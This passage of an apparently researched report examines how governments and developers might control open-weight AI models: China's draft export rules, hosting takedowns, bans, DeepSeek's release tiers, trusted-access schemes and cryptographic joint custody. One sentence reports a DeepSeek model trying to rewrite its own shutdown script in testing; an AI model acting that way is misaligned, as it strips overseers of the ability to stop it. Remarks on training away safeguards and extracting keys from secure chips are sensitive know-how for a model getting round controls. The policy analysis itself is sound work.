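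Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but meets the draft's criteria through its ranking. The controls would still hardly affect most of these models, because the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Rong expects this exemption to cover V4-Pro and the published versions of K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The exemption would not cover ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

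Unpublished models don't qualify for that exemption, but the ministry promises "automatic" licences to developers who want to release the technology as open source, with approval more or less as soon as they file. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces without a licence. Installing an unpublished restricted model on servers abroad would require a licence, with easier terms if the Chinese company owns the servers.

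The public could comment until 15 November, but registration began at once. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register before they license the listed technologies for use abroad or transfer ownership of them. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account affiliated with state television.

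CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* interprets the draft as a sign of a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. The draft is fairly generous to open releases, but it would create an approval step at which officials could start refusing requests, or stop answering them, without another law. It also restricts AI techniques for finding software flaws and bans the export of techniques for generating malicious code. A successor to GLM-5.3 that was much better at hacking might fall under these provisions even if it stayed below every size limit.

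China may eventually pass a general AI law as well. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the legislature included one in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but that no official draft had appeared by August.

| Rule | Threshold | Weights already public | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule on closed weights, January 2025 | 10^26 operations | Exempt | Commerce never enforced it and deleted it in November 2026 |
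| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations for the full duties | Developer keeps its duties above the threshold | In force |
| China's draft export controls | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion weights or a top-ten ranking | Exempt | Draft, with compulsory registration |
| US rule on remote use of chips | About 760 H100s at one site or a linked group | Outside the rule | In force |

### One country's rules and another country's models

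Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. A US rule requiring a licence to publish strong weights would bind Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but officials worry more about other companies' open models. The rule would bind Moonshot and Z.ai only as far as they need something from the United States, such as chips or customers.

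American restrictions can also make foreign weights more attractive. After the June order, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers around the world to use open-weight models so they could control their own fate.

For the same reason, Beijing could do more than Washington to slow the spread of weights. Refusing a few licences would keep the next K3 or GLM off the internet, at least until someone else caught up. Hospitals and governments outside China that use these models in case America cuts off their access would then depend on Chinese licensing decisions.

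### Hosting sites

Most people who want weights get them from Hugging Face, a company with offices, bank accounts and lawyers. The United States has no law against hosting particular models, but if Congress passed one, officials could enforce it by sending the company a letter ordering it to take them down.

Such an order would not remove the file. Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, in China. People can also share files directly through BitTorrent, where everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted a torrent of them. Meta sent takedown demands to websites, but the weights kept circulating.

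K3 is much bigger and would take about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. That is inconvenient, but it wouldn't stop a criminal group or a foreign laboratory. Removing the official copy would still have some effect, mainly on people who use whatever is easiest to find. The old encryption rules similarly affected people who used whatever came with their browser.

A government could instead let sites offer weights only to people who prove their identity. An article in Just Security argues that such checks would destroy the core of open access. The checks would also fail the first time an approved user reposted the file, unless the site could trace the leak. A site could trace leaks by giving each user a slightly different copy, but someone with two copies could compare them and obscure the differences.

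### Businesses

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether a government could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. American officials have discussed a ban on business use most.

The US Commerce Department could restrict weights under its existing power to prohibit deals involving information technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries. In 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software by Kaspersky, a Russian company. Antivirus software needs constant updates from its maker, so the ban soon made existing copies close to useless. Existing copies of K3 would keep working after a ban because they need nothing from Moonshot.

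Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Suppose an American start-up fine-tunes K3 on medical records and sells the result under its own name. Most people would call that a version of K3. But the start-up might instead train its own model on K3's answers, or use K3 to write a tenth of its training data. A narrow definition would be easy to evade, and a broad one would leave many companies unsure whether their products were legal.

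Enforcement would rely on audits, employees who report their employers, and signed declarations from suppliers. Large companies would probably obey, since one fine could cost more than they save by using a cheap model. Small ones might not, and criminals certainly wouldn't, which is why Amodei thinks a ban would miss the people he worries about. The Atlantic Council says that American start-ups and scientists regularly use open models and that a ban could weaken American competition. It wants the government to regulate what people do with models rather than the code itself.

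A narrower rule makes more sense. Governments might reasonably bar power companies or military suppliers from using models whose training nobody can check, because a developer could have hidden harmful behaviour in one. This rule is meant to protect the companies that follow it, so it doesn't matter that criminals ignore it.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every model, Chinese or American, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before anyone can offer it on the American market. This avoids the problem of nationality and would put real pressure on hosting companies. But when a model's weights are published, the test result applies only to the file the testers examined, and a customer can change that file the same day.

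A ban would weaken most countries' sovereignty more than that of the United States. An American company that gave up K3 could switch to a domestic closed model, but a company in Brazil or Kenya would have to buy from a foreign supplier whose government might cut off its access.

### Individuals

The United States, the EU and China have no general law against possessing a model's weights. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a US bill that would come close to one. It would ban imports of AI technology from China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, and critics pointed out that this might cover downloading DeepSeek. The bill has not become law.

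Nobody could enforce such a law evenly. The file sits on an ordinary drive, which police can't search without first suspecting the owner. Running K3 on 16 H200 chips uses about 11 kilowatts for the chips, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Suppose 1,000 people in a country had copies, and a threat of prison persuaded each of them to delete theirs with 99% probability. If they decided independently, the chance that no copy survived would be

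0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. The ten or so people who kept theirs would probably include the ones the law was for.

Governments can still prosecute people for what they do with a model, and laws against breaking into computers apply whichever model the intruder used. Governments can also monitor the hardware that models run on. Few individuals own 16 H200s, so most people who want to run the largest models have to rent hardware, and a cloud company can check its customers' identities and cut off those it catches attacking someone. Chatham House likewise suggests that governments should control access to running models as one layer among several.

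This works only for models too big to run at home. Smaller models keep improving, and one that fits on a laptop can run without a cloud company. This approach also requires the cloud company to know what its customers are running. The company could compare stored files with a list of digital fingerprints, but these are short codes that change completely whenever a file changes, so altering one of K3's 2.8 trillion weights would defeat the check. To do better, the company would have to inspect what its customers' models do, which would expose the private data that many of them run their own models to protect.

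## What lies between free release and control by a few?

A developer can delay publishing a model, publish only models that pass certain tests, or keep the weights and give approved outsiders extra access. Governments can pay for models of their own, and several parties can hold one model jointly so that none of them can use it alone. These arrangements differ in who holds the weights, who may use the model, who decides, and what happens when something goes wrong.

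### Delayed release

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model's attack skills. Everyone else could use the model with safeguards through Z.ai's service, which cost from $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai alone chose the length of the delay. eWeek quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed weights for safety reasons.

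Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control once it released the weights, Axios reported. The model's Hugging Face page has since listed about 410,000 downloads in one month, though that count can include repeat downloads by the same person.

Two weeks is long enough to run some tests but not to repair much software. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every three months, the pace assumed earlier, then in half a month they fix

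1 − 0.5^(0.5 ÷ 3) ≈ 11%

of them. Z.ai also used the time to strengthen the model's safeguards, which do little good once anyone can train them away for a few thousand dollars. Its offer to scan open-source projects for their maintainers was probably worth more.

A delay could instead end when defenders are ready, for example when maintainers have patched 80% of the serious flaws that the model found. At the same pace, that would take about seven months. By then another developer might have published an equally capable model, in which case Z.ai would have lost customers without protecting anyone for much longer.

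### Using the time to adapt

Toner would rather prepare for the spread of dangerous capabilities than try to stop it for good. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer", and she thinks governments should put most of their effort into using that time.

Any given AI ability takes less computing power to reproduce over time, so a government that wants to stop people from getting AI help with making smallpox has to police smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of soil. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already made a similar case, adding that restrictions block useful work as well as harmful work.

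Toner still supports short delays, since they make the buffer longer. Better forecasting does too:

buffer = warning before the capability appears + capability lag

If testers can see a capability coming four months ahead, and open-weight models match it five months after it appears, defenders have nine months to prepare. A hospital can spend the early months listing its old machines and hiring someone to look after them, although it can't patch flaws that nobody has found yet.

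For biology, Toner suggests screening orders for DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and building the capacity to make vaccines quickly. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. A vaccine factory takes years to build, so a buffer of months helps only if the work is well under way. Toner admits the buffer may be too short, and she doesn't apply her argument to the danger of people losing control of AI.

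*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) describes what institutions would have to do during the buffer in cybersecurity. They would first have to decide whom to help first. The paper suggests starting either with companies that protect many customers at once or with services such as water and electricity, taking into account how long each would need to recover. Institutions would then have to turn a model into a tool that a water utility can use safely, test it on a simulated copy of the plant, and send engineers to install it at the organisations that need it.

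They expect markets to do this slowly, because small hospitals and ports are poor customers. As a warning, they cite China, which kept COVID-19 out for about two years. Its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones and too few of its old people took them, so many died when the restrictions ended.

The US health research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch software flaws in hospitals. Spread across the country's roughly 6,000 hospitals, $40 million is less than $7,000 each. That may pay for developing a good tool, but not for anyone to run it. The people who review security reports are also short of time. OpenUK, a group that promotes open technology, reports that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, was receiving more reports than it could review.

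### Tiers of release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that developers publish a model's weights only if they have credible evidence that they can keep its risks down. Government AI safety institutes would develop the risk thresholds and the tests. Without common standards, one company can hold back a model as dangerous while another publishes a similar one after hardly any testing.

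DeepSeek announced its own tiers on 3 December 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the company will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight and closed models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation, and loss of control.

- **L1** models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish them after its ordinary safety assessment.
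- **L2** models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but not the closed frontier. They need further risk analysis, safeguards and the approval of an ethics committee.
- **L3** models match or beat the closed frontier. DeepSeek will publish them only if it documents a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

DeepSeek will approve the downloadable model separately from the hosted service and test it without the filters that run on its servers. This matters because Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without those filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). But removing the filters is a weaker test than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, in which researchers also trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it.

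Because the tiers are relative, a model's tier can change while its abilities stay the same. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on a test of attack skills and DeepSeek has a model that scores 54, which makes it L2. If another company publishes one that scores 55, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 the same day. Its marginal risk has fallen, which is a fair reason for a lighter procedure, but many small increases in risk can still add up to a large one. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that DeepSeek's assessors must also record a model's cumulative contribution to risk, which would address this problem if the committee gives it enough weight.

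The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and staff, and it may invite outside experts. DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish the analysis behind an L3 decision. Under the policy, nobody outside the company can overrule a decision.

Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, restricted some abilities in the public release of its M4 model and will offer them separately to a few research institutions in China, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. How much this protects people depends on how hard it is to train those abilities back into the public version.

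### Mandatory testing

Company policies bind only the companies that adopt them. The rule Amodei called for in July 2026 would cover every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The developer would hold the weights until an agency decided that the model had passed.

Even if the same rule applied to open and closed models, they would need different tests, because testers can count filters and monitoring as protection only while the developer runs the model. The same model could therefore pass when offered as a service but fail when its weights are released for download.

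Some errors are unavoidable. Suppose an agency tests 20 models a year, two of them dangerous, and judges 90% of each kind correctly. It will wrongly block 1.8 harmless models a year and let through 0.2 dangerous ones, or one every five years. If the dangerous model is closed, its developer can withdraw it. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the agency might use a stricter standard for open models, one that catches 99% of dangerous models but also blocks 30% of harmless ones. If all 20 models were open, a dangerous one would get through only once in 50 years, but the agency would block more than five harmless ones every year. Developers of open models would see this as discrimination, with some justification, but wrongly approving an open model can do more harm than wrongly approving a closed one.

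The British and American tests of Kimi K3 and the EU's testing duties cover part of this, but the United States, the EU and China do not require models to pass an independent test of this kind before publication.

### Trusted access

Under trusted access, the developer keeps the weights and gives vetted people a version of the model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI started such a scheme for security work in February 2026, and its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members prove their identity. Those in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can help analyse a program without its source code. Anthropic chose a smaller group to use its Mythos Preview model under Project Glasswing.

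The main advantage is that a mistake need not be permanent. Suppose each approved user has a 0.1% chance of being a criminal or having an account stolen. Among 50 users, the chance of at least one bad one is about 5%, but among 5,000 it is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99%

A scheme large enough to include small organisations will therefore almost certainly admit some attackers. The developer has to notice them and end their access, which it can do only because it still runs the model.

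Critics usually complain that trusted access leaves small defenders out. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that Glasswing's first partners were at the leading edge of the software industry, while hospitals, utilities and port authorities often lag far behind. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models keep strong defensive tools from being concentrated in a few rich organisations.

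Giving small defenders access wouldn't solve the whole problem. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) argues that it makes sense for the largest software makers to get access first. But it also argues that Mythos is probably least useful on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software, because little of its training data resembled them. Many small defenders depend on these systems.

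OpenAI replies that it wants to serve defenders "large and small", and that nobody should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Another reply is that small companies don't need the strongest models yet. The security executive Phil Venables says in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) that companies that panicked at being refused Mythos could run an ordinary model on their code and still find plenty of flaws. If he's right, exclusion hurts defenders less than they fear. But attackers can use ordinary models too, so keeping Mythos from them also protects people less than it seems to.

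Privacy is a harder problem. OpenAI warns that it may limit access to its less restricted models for customers who want it to keep no records, because it couldn't then see misuse. A hospital may therefore have to choose between using one of these models and keeping its patient data to itself. It could avoid that choice by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

### Public and jointly funded models

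A government, or a group of them, could also pay for a model and own it. In 2022 an international group of more than 1,000 researchers published BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, which they had trained on a French public supercomputer. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus, along with its training code and the means to reconstruct its data. The larger version has 70 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to

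6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations

That is about one and a half times the compute used to train DeepSeek's R1, but only a sixteenth of 10^26 operations, a common legal threshold for the largest models.

Governments could afford a bigger run. At the speed and price assumed earlier for an H100 chip, a final training run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs $56 million. Developers also pay for failed experiments, data, staff and the training that turns a raw model into a useful agent, and they have to start again within months to keep up. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that countries can share costs of more than a billion Swiss francs a year for decades. Its richer members pay more, but each member has one vote.

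Public ownership determines who controls a model, but not who may use it. If the owners publish the weights, as the Swiss did, the risk of misuse is the same as for any other open model of equal ability. If they keep the weights private, citizens depend on their governments instead of on a company. A project run by several governments with equal votes would be harder for one president to capture than a national one. The most likely failure is that the members argue about money and the model arrives a year late. Even a late model could serve as a fallback for a hospital whose foreign supplier has cut it off.

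### Splitting a secret

In the 1990s, people fought over cryptography because it gave everyone the same tool. But cryptography can also divide control over a single thing. In 1979, Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently published ways to split a secret among several holders so that they can recover it only if at least a chosen number of them combine their shares.

Shamir's method uses the point where a line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the secret is 7. Whoever splits it picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

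y = 7 + 3x

Ana gets the point (1, 10), Ben gets (2, 13) and Chloe gets (3, 16). Ana and Ben can work out the slope, (13 − 10) ÷ (2 − 1) = 3, and go back one step from Ana's point to find that the line crosses the vertical axis at 10 − 3 = 7. Any other pair can do the same. Ana can't do it alone, because a line of any slope can pass through her point, and each crosses the axis at a different place.

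Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime instead of ordinary numbers, because with ordinary numbers a single share can reveal something about the secret. For example, if Ben knows that the slope is a whole number, he can work out from 13 = secret + 2 × slope that the secret is odd.

To require three holders out of five, use a parabola, which takes three points to fix. With

y = 7 + 2x + x²

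the five holders get 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42, at x = 1 to 5. The holders of the first three points recover the secret with

3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7

and other groups of three use other multipliers. Two holders learn nothing, because whatever secret they guess, there is a curve of this kind that fits it and both their points.

Suppose each holder has a 10% chance a year of being robbed or bribed. If these events are independent, the chance that this happens to at least three of the five in a given year is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder. Two holders can also lose their shares or refuse to help without blocking the rest. But if all five are companies in one country, a single government order can cover every share. The split limits state power only if the holders answer to different governments.

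ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system, uses a similar arrangement. Seven people around the world each hold part of a key that protects the backups of the system's master key, and five of these people are needed to restore the master key from a backup.

### Running a model that nobody holds

To put a model under joint custody, its developer would encrypt the weights and split the key among the custodians. Each share would be a few dozen bytes, even for a model the size of Kimi K3, and the encrypted file could be stored anywhere. The developer would have to delete the unencrypted weights, but it couldn't prove that it had kept no copy.

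The scheme fails when the model is used. When three holders combine their shares, the computer that runs the model has the whole file in readable form. Whoever controls that computer can copy the file and run the copy without anyone's permission. Giving the holders new shares wouldn't help, since a thief with a copy no longer needs the key.

The holders would therefore need to run the model without assembling it. One way is to give each of them some of its layers. A user's text goes to the first holder, who does part of the calculation and sends the result to the next. In 2022 a project called Petals ran BLOOM this way across separate computers, at about one token a second. BLOOM's weights were public, and the purpose was to share hardware. If the weights were secret, the holders could still pool their layers privately. And if one holder were absent, the model would stop unless someone else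 had a copy of that holder's layers.

A stronger method keeps every weight split even during the calculation. Addition is easy. Suppose Ana and Ben also hold shares of a second secret, 5, from the line y = 5 + 4x. Ana adds her two shares, 10 + 9 = 19, and Ben adds his, 13 + 13 = 26. Their results lie on a line that crosses the axis at 12, the sum of the secrets 7 and 5. Neither of them has seen either secret. Multiplication takes extra messages between the holders, and a language model needs billions of multiplications for every token.

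In 2023 a system called PUMA ran a model with 7 billion weights this way across three computers. It took about five minutes per token, so a 500-token answer would take nearly 42 hours. A later system took less than a minute per token with a model of 13 billion weights, but the same answer would still take several hours. Kimi K3 uses eight times as many weights for each token, and nobody appears to have run a frontier model this way.

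Secure chips are much faster. Nvidia's H100 and later chips can keep a model encrypted except inside protected hardware. The holders would release their shares only after the hardware had proved that it was running an approved program, one that answers questions but never exports the weights. This requires trusting the chipmaker and whoever houses the machine. In October 2025, researchers with physical access to protected Intel and AMD processors extracted secret keys from them using equipment that cost under $1,000. They showed that the stolen keys could undermine the protection on Nvidia's chips.

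None of these methods stops three dishonest holders from secretly combining their shares, or stops a user from distilling the model through its answers.

### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Misuse | Concentration of power | If it fails | Trial so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Defenders get a head start | Low once the weights are out | Nobody can recall the weights | Two weeks for GLM-5.3 |
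| Tiers of release | Limited if the tests are good | Developers keep the strongest models | Nobody can recall a model placed too low | DeepSeek's policy, too new to judge |
| Mandatory testing | Limited wherever the law applies | Adds a government veto | The developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open one | Partial |
| Trusted access | Limited by vetting and monitoring | High, since the developer chooses the users | The developer can ban the user | OpenAI and Anthropic, since 2026 |
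| Public models | Depends on whether the owners publish | Adds an independent supplier | The model arrives late or weak | BLOOM and Apertus, both behind the frontier |
| Joint custody | Limited while the holders stay honest | Shared among the holders | One complete copy ends it | None for a frontier model |

Of the arrangements tried so far, trusted access deals best with misuse but leaves the most power with the developer. Delayed publication leaves the developer with the least power but deals worst with misuse. Joint custody could in principle do well on both counts, but nobody has tried it.

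Some of these arrangements can be combined. For example, five countries could fund a model, run it on secure chips and require three of the five votes to change who may use it. Once an equally capable open-weight model existed, they could publish the weights with little added risk. A leading private company has little commercial reason to give up sole custody of its best model, so the first trial of joint custody would probably need a publicly funded model.
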